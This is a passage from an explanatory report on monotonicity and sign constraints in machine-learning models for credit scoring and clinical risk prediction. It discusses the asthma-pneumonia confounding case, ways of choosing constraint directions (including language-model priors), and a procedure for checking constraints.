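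FinRegLab's policy report *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) also separates the two needs. It raises the issue of how to describe a model's behaviour reliably, and separately the issue of whether to tell applicants more about how and why particular features affected the decision. A monotonicity constraint helps with the second, because a notice that names a feature then also implies which direction of change in that feature would be an improvement.

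### What a model should never count against someone

Wang and Gupta say a constraint can express the norm that a model should not penalise good attributes, such as paying a bill early. They also suggest that fines should not fall as an offence becomes more serious, and that an emergency department may want to treat first the patient who has waited longer, if all else is equal.

A sign or monotonicity constraint makes one part of the model's behaviour public. Wang and Gupta say the constraints are fairly easy to explain to laypeople, though they support this with examples, not a test on laypeople.

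The full experiment on the Taiwanese credit-card data used all 24 features and constrained the payment delays for six months. Test accuracy fell from 82.02 to 80.86 per cent, while training accuracy fell by less than 0.1 percentage points. The paper attributes the drop in test accuracy to the randomness of the sample. The choice of test cases alone is unlikely to explain it, because the two models would have to disagree on about a fifth of the 6,000 test cases for a gap this large to be within the normal range of chance.

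The constraints did not measurably lower the AUC in a larger experiment with 619,327 requests from American teachers for classroom funding. Wang and Gupta required that the score never fall as a school's poverty level or the number of students who would benefit increased. With 28 features, the AUC was 0.746 with and without the constraints. The constraints reduced the largest gap in positive prediction rates in favor of a richer group over a poorer one from 0.75 to 0.26 percentage points.

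Wang and Gupta warn that all relevant features need constraints, because a penalty can also act through correlated features. They add that the method does not apply directly to inputs without a natural order, such as addresses and photographs.

### Explanations with a proof

Monotonicity does help with faithfulness when it applies to every feature. *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2021) gives fast algorithms for two types of explanation. A sufficient explanation is a minimal set of features whose actual values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. Removing any feature from the set would break the guarantee. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that could change the prediction if they took other values.

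Their example is a classifier that grades students. Each mark is between 0 and 10, and the final score is the larger of two numbers:

0.3 × quiz + 0.6 × exam + 0.1 × homework, or the mark for an optional project

A score of at least 9 earns an A. One student has 10 for the quiz, 10 for the exam, 5 for homework and no project, which gives 9.5 and an A. To find a sufficient explanation, the algorithm takes one feature at a time and follows these steps:

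1. Create two versions of the student, one with the feature at its minimum and one with it at its maximum.
2. If both versions get the same grade, drop the feature from the explanation and leave it at the minimum in one version and the maximum in the other.
3. If the grades differ, keep the feature in the explanation and restore its actual value in both versions.

| Feature | Grade at minimum | Grade at maximum | Result |
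|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz | C | A | Keep |
| Exam | E | A | Keep |
| Homework | A | A | Drop |
| Project | A | A | Drop |

The explanation is that the student scored 10 on both the quiz and the exam. Anyone with these two marks gets an A, regardless of their homework and project marks.

The proof uses the fact that every student with the same quiz and exam marks lies between the two final versions on every feature. A monotone classifier must give that student a grade between the grades of the two versions. Both are A, so the student also gets an A. Without monotonicity, some combination in the middle could produce a different grade, and the algorithm might have to check every combination. With 20 yes-or-no features there are more than a million combinations, while this algorithm needs two predictions per feature, or 40 in total.

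It needs no access to the model's internals. By contrast, *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) first converts the classifier into a logical diagram, which can grow exponentially with the number of features. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) notes that researchers had known since 2005 how to find sufficient explanations of monotone models efficiently. It extends the result to explanations that hold for a chosen share of possible cases, such as 95 per cent, if the cases the model classifies as positive can be counted efficiently.

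Marques-Silva and colleagues compared their method with Anchor, a popular tool that looks for rules that hold with high probability. They counted an explanation as wrong if it failed for even one possible case, whether or not that case ever occurs in practice. By that standard, 64.1 per cent of Anchor's explanations were wrong on a bankruptcy dataset and 18.8 per cent on a diabetes dataset, though the tests covered only 39 and 69 cases respectively. Their method was also faster than Anchor and gave explanations of about the same length.

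The algorithm's main limitation is that it requires the classifier to be monotone in every feature, but most practical models constrain only some. A modeller can still use it by fixing the unconstrained features at their actual values, since the classifier is monotone in the rest. The explanation is then correct but may be long. For the prostate cancer model, it would have to include all 14 unconstrained features, whether or not they mattered for the patient.

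One case can also have several correct explanations, and the order in which the algorithm examines the features determines which one it finds. Cases in the diabetes data had more than five on average. A lender could pick the most convenient one to give to an applicant. Listing them all would prevent this, but Marques-Silva and colleagues prove that deciding whether a case has more than a certain number of explanations is computationally hard in general. In their experiments, however, listing them all took very little extra time.

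### When a plausible model hides a problem

Critics can object that people may mistake a plausible model for a correct one. A constraint forces the direction of a feature's effect to match what the designers expected, so the match is no evidence that they were right. The neurologists rated how willing they were to follow the rules, and willingness can rise even if the rules get no better. In the dementia study, accuracy rose by only 0.1 percentage points.

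Suppressing an unexpected sign can also hide evidence of a problem in the data. In the late-payments example, the negative coefficient suggested that the lifetime count might stand in for the length of the credit history, which was not recorded. With the coefficient constrained to zero, nobody has a reason to look for the missing variable, and readers may conclude that the feature is irrelevant. The same could happen with age in the blood-pressure example, where correcting each patient's reading required a negative coefficient. In the pneumonia records, the surprising sign for asthma pointed to a difference in treatment that could also distort other coefficients, including some whose signs doctors have no expectations about.

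Pazzani and colleagues accept part of this objection. They write that trying to explain violations might lead to new insights, and that users could tolerate violations that were necessary for accuracy. But they reply that the violations in the dementia rules were not necessary. Their results also suggest that many were noise in the sample, and that most of the effort of explaining them all would have been wasted. Before simplification, the unconstrained lists had 18.63 conditions on average, including 12.13 violations, and were 86.0 per cent accurate. Simplifying them removed about ten of the violations and raised accuracy to 90.6 per cent.

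A modeller can also keep the warning by fitting both models and using the unconstrained one for diagnosis. For each binding constraint in a linear model, the modeller can record the unconstrained coefficient, its standard error and the increase in training error. An estimate many standard errors on the wrong side of zero needs an explanation before the modeller suppresses it. For trees and networks, the modeller can compare the two models' curves and predictions, as Vallon and colleagues did. Their two models had equal AUCs, so the constraints did not harm the overall ranking of patients, but some irregularities in the unconstrained curves may still have been real.

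This reply works only if someone makes the comparison and discloses the result. A refused applicant sees reasons from the constrained model and can't tell which patterns the constraints suppress. The Colorado law will let applicants see and correct their own data, but a suppressed sign comes from the records of thousands of other borrowers. Only the lender, or a regulator with access to the lender's data, can check whether the suppressed sign was a warning.

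## How are the directions chosen, and what happens when one is wrong?

Someone has to supply the direction for every constraint, drawing on experts, published studies, regulation, the training data or a language model. These sources do not all describe the same relationship between a feature and the outcome, and many wrong directions are correct for a different relationship from the one being constrained.

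### Experts, published studies and regulation

When asked only whether a feature "increases risk", an expert may think of an overall correlation or a cause. The question should therefore specify that all other features are held fixed, as it did in the prostate cancer study.

Published studies can be less conclusive than experts expect, as with asthma and death from COVID-19. *Assessment of the Association of COPD and Asthma with In-Hospital Mortality* combined seven studies with 10,136 patients and found an odds ratio of 0.87 for asthma (confidence interval 0.68 to 1.10), so the direction was unclear. *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality* combined Spanish studies and found lower odds of death in patients with asthma, with an odds ratio of 0.78 (0.69 to 0.88). Many doctors would assume that asthma makes death more likely, but a modeller who finds evidence like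 this has good reason to leave the feature unconstrained.

Regulation rarely specifies signs, but it often requires reasons for a refusal, and those are hard to give if a feature raises risk in one part of its range and lowers it in another. In the GitHub discussion that Garve started, a participant from a regulated business described a model in which risk is high at both ends of the debt scale. A lender using it might refuse some applicants for having too much debt and others for having too little. Another participant, who built insurance models in Canada, reported that managers sometimes asked for certain directions, but had no legal documents to cite.

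### Directions from the training data

Constraint signs chosen from correlations in the data can be wrong. Hall (2020), in a notebook on the Taiwanese credit-card records, lists each feature's correlation with default and announces an automated rule for choosing constraints. Some correlations are clear, such as 0.325 for the latest repayment status, but those for the six monthly bill amounts lie between −0.020 and −0.005. With 30,000 records, the standard error is about 0.006, so the weakest could easily be positive in another sample. Even a reliable negative correlation might only reflect that customers with high credit limits run up larger bills and default less. Among customers with the same limit, a larger bill could well mean more risk.

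Taking the signs from the same data also removes the main reason to trust them, which is their agreement with data that played no part in choosing them. If experts name ten directions without seeing the data, and each has an even chance of matching by luck, all ten match with a probability of 1 in 1,024, so a full match is evidence that the experts know something. Directions read off the data always match it, whether or not they are true. Choosing the signs on a separate part of the records reduces the influence of chance but doesn't remove confounding. In the pneumonia records discussed below, this method would force the classifier to treat asthma as lowering the risk of death.

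### Asking a language model

Language models have read much of the literature that experts draw on. Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Know but Don't Say*, turn this knowledge into priors for a regression. Their method, LoID, has three steps:

1. For each feature, write ten sentences such as "The impact of age on stroke is" and read off the probabilities that the next word is "positive" or "negative".
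2. Let p be the probability of "positive" divided by the sum of the two, and compute log(p / (1 − p)) for each sentence.
3. Use the mean and standard deviation of the ten values as the mean and standard deviation of a normal prior for the coefficient.

If the answers depend on the phrasing, the prior is wide and the data count for more. Rezaeimanesh and colleagues tested the method on 15 datasets after deliberately making the training data unrepresentative, for example by removing certain age groups. They compared it with AutoElicit, which asks a language model to play various experts and write out the priors. These are some of the AUCs:

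| Dataset | Unrepresentative data, no prior | With LoID | With AutoElicit | Representative data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 0.414 | 0.745 | 0.514 | 0.809 |
| Head and neck cancer | 0.542 | 0.696 | 0.609 | 0.998 |
| Kidney disease | 0.822 | 0.901 | 0.320 | 0.993 |
| Bank marketing | 0.780 | 0.652 | 0.692 | 0.878 |

The cancer data were never public, so the language model can't have memorised them. AutoElicit had an AUC of 0.320 for kidney disease, so it ranked most pairs of patients backwards, which suggests that some directions were wrong.

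Rezaeimanesh and colleagues report that LoID closed 42 per cent of the gap to representative data on average, counting datasets where the method did harm as zero. Including the harm, which occurred mainly on the bank marketing data, lowers the average to about 34 per cent. They attribute the failure on that data to customers' responses to repeated calls varying from one campaign to the next, which leaves little general knowledge to extract.

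On data from a power plant, the priors had plausible directions but the wrong sizes, and they did far worse than a generic prior centred on zero. A sign constraint would use only the direction, so it might have avoided this problem, but the study did not test one. The results also depended heavily on the number of sentences. Going from ten to fifteen lowered the AUC for stroke from 0.69 to 0.39. The wording can also be ambiguous. "The impact of smoking on stroke is negative" can mean that smoking is harmful, in which case the coefficient should be positive.

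### When no single direction fits

Some effects are U-shaped. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) fitted additive models to hospital records. Among pneumonia patients, the risk of death was lowest at body temperatures between 36 and 40°C, somewhat higher below that range and much higher above 40.5°C. An increasing constraint would make the model rate a dangerously cold patient as no riskier than one with a normal temperature. It would also misrepresent the effect of age in their model of 30-day hospital readmission, where the risk was low for newborns, slightly raised between 3 and 15 months, nearly flat until 50 and higher in old age.

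The modeller can split a feature whose effect changes direction at its turning point, as Kato and colleagues did with pH. If the turning point is unknown, an InterpretML developer suggested that participants in Garve's discussion try several candidates, make the curve monotone on each side, and keep the version that changes the original curve least. Koklev leaves to future work constraints that apply to only part of a feature's range.

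The order of the codes can also be wrong. In the Taiwanese records, education is 1 for graduate school, 2 for university, 3 for high school and 4 for "others". A modeller who believes that education lowers risk must constrain risk to rise with the code, which also forces "others" to have the highest risk. The repayment codes are worse because some are undocumented. The documentation that Hall reproduces defines −1 as paying on time and 1 to 9 as months of delay, but the records also contain −2 and 0. At least a quarter of customers have a 0 in any given month. Imposing an increasing constraint means assuming that these undocumented codes are in order of risk.

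Medical records often use 0 for a test that nobody ordered or a result assumed to be normal. In the pneumonia data, 91 per cent of patients have a recorded heart rate of 0. If low values of a measurement are dangerous and the modeller constrains predicted risk to fall as the measurement rises, the model must assign the highest risk to patients coded 0, although most of them were healthy enough not to need the test.

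An effect can also reverse in a subgroup. Caruana and colleagues found that the risk of dying from pneumonia rose with age among patients without cancer but fell with age among those with cancer, possibly because childhood cancers differ from adult ones. A constraint that risk must not fall with age would apply to both groups, so it would prevent the model from learning the decline among patients with cancer.

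A single feature can combine subgroups that need opposite signs. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* studied people with severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Compared with patients without asthma, those with stable asthma had lower odds of dying in intensive care (odds ratio 0.57, confidence interval 0.33 to 0.98), and those having an acute attack had much higher odds (4.01, 1.35 to 11.97). If a feature records only whether a patient has asthma, neither sign is right for both groups. Using separate features for stable asthma and acute attacks would allow each to have the right sign.

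### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known conflict between a learned sign and medical knowledge comes from a mid-1990s American project to identify pneumonia patients who could safely be treated at home. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) used the records of 14,199 adults with pneumonia, about 11 per cent of whom died. Their program learned if-then rules from 9,847 of the patients, and they tested the rules on the rest. The doctors wanted a death rate of at most about 1 per cent among patients labelled low-risk. One set of rules met this target, labelling 1,419 test patients low-risk, 14 of whom died.

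But all these patients were in hospital, so the rules predicted who would survive with hospital care. Ambrosino and colleagues acknowledged that sending low-risk patients home meant assuming they would do equally well there.

Caruana and colleagues recount that a rule-based system in the project learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real, because doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they were less likely to die than the general population. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent home some of the patients who most needed treatment.

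The project's most accurate models were neural networks, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers decided not to try the networks on patients and chose logistic regression instead. They could have corrected the asthma effect in the networks, for instance by removing the feature, but they couldn't tell what similar patterns the networks contained. The logistic regression model also had a negative coefficient for asthma, but they could see it and change it to zero or a positive number.

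Their concern about similar patterns was justified. When Caruana and colleagues later fitted an additive model to the same 14,199 patients, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared protective. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) reports that, after adjustment for the other recorded features, the odds of death were 20 per cent lower with asthma, 18 per cent lower with chronic lung disease and more than 30 per cent lower with a history of chest pain.

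Intensive treatment is a plausible explanation, but the records cannot prove it because they contain no patients treated at home. It may also be incomplete, since all the patients in the sepsis study were critically ill and those with stable asthma still did better.

### What forcing the sign would change

Whether to force a non-negative sign for asthma depends on what the prediction is for. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the risk under current care from the risk under a specified treatment. A hospital needs the first to predict how many patients will die if it carries on as before, while a doctor needs the second to decide whether to send someone home.

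Suppose 11 per cent of patients without asthma die in hospital. If the odds of death are 20 per cent lower with asthma, about 9 per cent of otherwise similar patients with asthma die. Suppose also that 20 per cent of these asthma patients would die if they stayed at home, a figure invented for this example.

| Model | Predicted risk with asthma | Error under current care | Error if treated at home |
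|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 9% | None | 11 points too low |
| Asthma can't lower the risk | about 11% | 2 points too high | 9 points too low |
| Coefficient raised by hand to give 20% | 20% | 11 points too high | None |

The constraint makes predictions of risk under current care less accurate, and it makes the treatment decision safer only in some cases. If the hospital sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 10 per cent, the constraint keeps patients with asthma in hospital, but with a cut-off of 12 per cent they go home anyway. A binding sign constraint sets the coefficient to zero, which is not an estimate of asthma's effect on risk without treatment, and a positive value has to come from outside the data.

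*The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests adding a feature that records earlier treatment and retraining the model, after which asthma itself would probably raise the predicted risk. This requires treatment records and enough patients with asthma who did not receive the treatment.

Adding the treatment to the model can also create a new misleading sign. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a heart disease model from New Zealand that includes the use of blood pressure medicine. For one 75-year-old smoker, it predicts a five-year risk of 15 per cent with the medicine and 11 per cent without it. This is probably because people take the medicine when they already have high blood pressure, and the model does not include that diagnosis. Constraining the model so that the medicine can't raise the predicted risk would remove a useful warning sign, and the model still wouldn't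 estimate the medicine's effect.

Two of their other examples have different causes:

- **Selection.** Among heart patients, those with obesity die less often. Obesity is itself a common cause of heart disease, so heart patients without it are more likely to have some other, more dangerous cause.
- **Features that lie between cause and outcome.** A British model of COVID-19 deaths gave smokers a lower risk than non-smokers. It also included lung diseases that smoking causes, and these accounted for part of the harm. The result nearly led France to leave smokers out of its measures to protect vulnerable people.

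Treatment can reverse the direction of a feature's effect over only part of its range. Lengerich and colleagues examined three decades of intensive care records from one American hospital system. The risk of death rose as blood sodium climbed above the healthy range, then fell above 150 units, where doctors were more likely to give water and electrolytes. Requiring predicted risk to keep rising with sodium above the healthy range would remove this fall. The constrained model would suit deciding whom to treat, but it would overestimate deaths among patients who get treated.

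Recent models have the same problem. In *Risk Stratification for In-Hospital Mortality in Alzheimer's Disease*, anaemia, difficulty swallowing and admission to intensive care were each associated with lower odds of death, probably because they lead to patients getting closer attention.

### When the forbidden pattern comes back

Even a correct direction may not have the intended effect if the forbidden pattern shifts onto a correlated feature, as InterpretML's developers observed. Rich Caruana gave the extreme case in Garve's discussion, a dataset that contains the same feature twice. Suppose that the unconstrained score for zero, one and two missed payments is 0, 1 and 0.5, and that the modeller constrains only one of the two copies:

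| Missed payments | Constrained copy | Free copy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The first copy's constrained curve never falls, but the second copy compensates, so the total is exactly what it was before. The guarantee still holds formally, because raising the first copy while the second stays fixed never lowers the score, but no borrower can change one without the other. When features are merely correlated, the compensation is only partial and harder to spot.

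The documentation for InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* recommends applying isotonic regression after training. An early version of the code weighted each value on a curve by its number of training cases. With this weighting, if a curve that should rise instead falls from 0.4, based on 100 cases, to 0.3, based on 20, both values become their weighted average, 0.38.

Some participants in the discussion objected that this only changes what the model reports, and that a model trained under the constraint should be more accurate because its other curves can adapt. Caruana agreed that training under constraints is best if every feature needs one, since no unconstrained feature is then left to compensate. The developers also accept training under constraints where the true relationship is known to be monotone, as in some physical systems, but otherwise prefer to adjust the model after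 training. They base this preference on experience and on examples like the duplicated feature, and give no measurements of how often compensation occurs or how large it is.

Adjusting the model after training also has limits. InterpretML's documentation warns that the function changes one curve at a time and ignores terms that combine two features, so the modeller should leave out any such term that involves the constrained feature. By default, the function also sets the direction from a correlation, which brings back the problem of taking signs from the data.

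*Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) presents a tool for editing additive models and uses it on the pneumonia model to give patients with asthma an average risk, which it calls a conservative edit. The edit leaves the curves for chronic lung disease and chest pain unchanged, so chronic lung disease still lowers a patient's predicted risk, even if the patient also has asthma. Constraining asthma during training could make that reduction larger, because the two conditions often occur together. With either method, the modeller also has to examine the related features.

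### A checking procedure

Most of these mistakes are easier to catch before the constraint hides the evidence. A modeller can work through six steps:

1. **Write down the purpose and the directions before fitting anything.** For a medical model, van Geloven and colleagues recommend stating who the patients are, when the doctor will use the prediction and which treatment it assumes. This is also the time to check the order of the codes and the meaning of zeros and missing values.
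2. **Fit the model without constraints.** For each feature with an expected direction, count the violations. *Talking Trees* uses the index (B − A) / (B + A), where A is the number of test cases with at least one violation and B is the number without any. With 50 violations in 1,000 cases, the index is 0.9. It counts a tiny dip and a complete reversal equally, so the modeller should also record the size of each violation.
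3. **Inspect each violation and its uncertainty.** Refitting the model on resampled data shows how much a curve varies. Caruana and colleagues did this 100 times. The risk of death from pneumonia appeared to fall after the age of 100, but there were few such patients and the results were compatible with a flat curve. The asthma effect, by contrast, turned up in several kinds of model.
4. **Fit the constrained model, or adjust the curves.** Then compare the curves of correlated features before and after, and test what happens when those features change together, as they do in real cases.
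5. **Compare the two models on held-out data, overall and by subgroup.** Koklev advises lenders to do this on their own data, and his test with reversed directions can show whether the constraints matter at all.
6. **Record the reason for each direction,** along with its source, the unconstrained estimate and the decision.

The third step matters most, because the right response depends on the cause:

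| Finding | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Small dip where cases are few | Chance | Constrain |
| Risk high at both ends | U-shaped effect | Split the feature or leave it free |
| Reversal across the whole range | Wrong coding, or overlap with other features | Check the codes, then the other features |
| Reversal in one group | Interaction | Separate the groups or leave the feature free |
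| Clear reversal where patients get extra care | Treatment | Decide which risk the model should predict |

The comparison in the fifth step can't always show whether a direction is right. Held-out patients come from the same hospitals and received the same care as the training patients, so the unconstrained pneumonia model would pass the test, and a constraint that protects patients with asthma would look like a mistake. A gain in accuracy doesn't prove that a direction is right either, because in small samples a constraint in the wrong direction can reduce error if the true effect is less than about 0.84 standard errors from zero.

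The record of reasons therefore helps later users decide whether to keep a constraint. For asthma, it might state that the direction is increasing, that it comes from doctors' knowledge of untreated patients, that the unconstrained model gave asthma patients 20 per cent lower odds of death, and that the model is for deciding whom to admit. Someone who wants to use the same model to forecast deaths in hospital can then see that they should remove this constraint.
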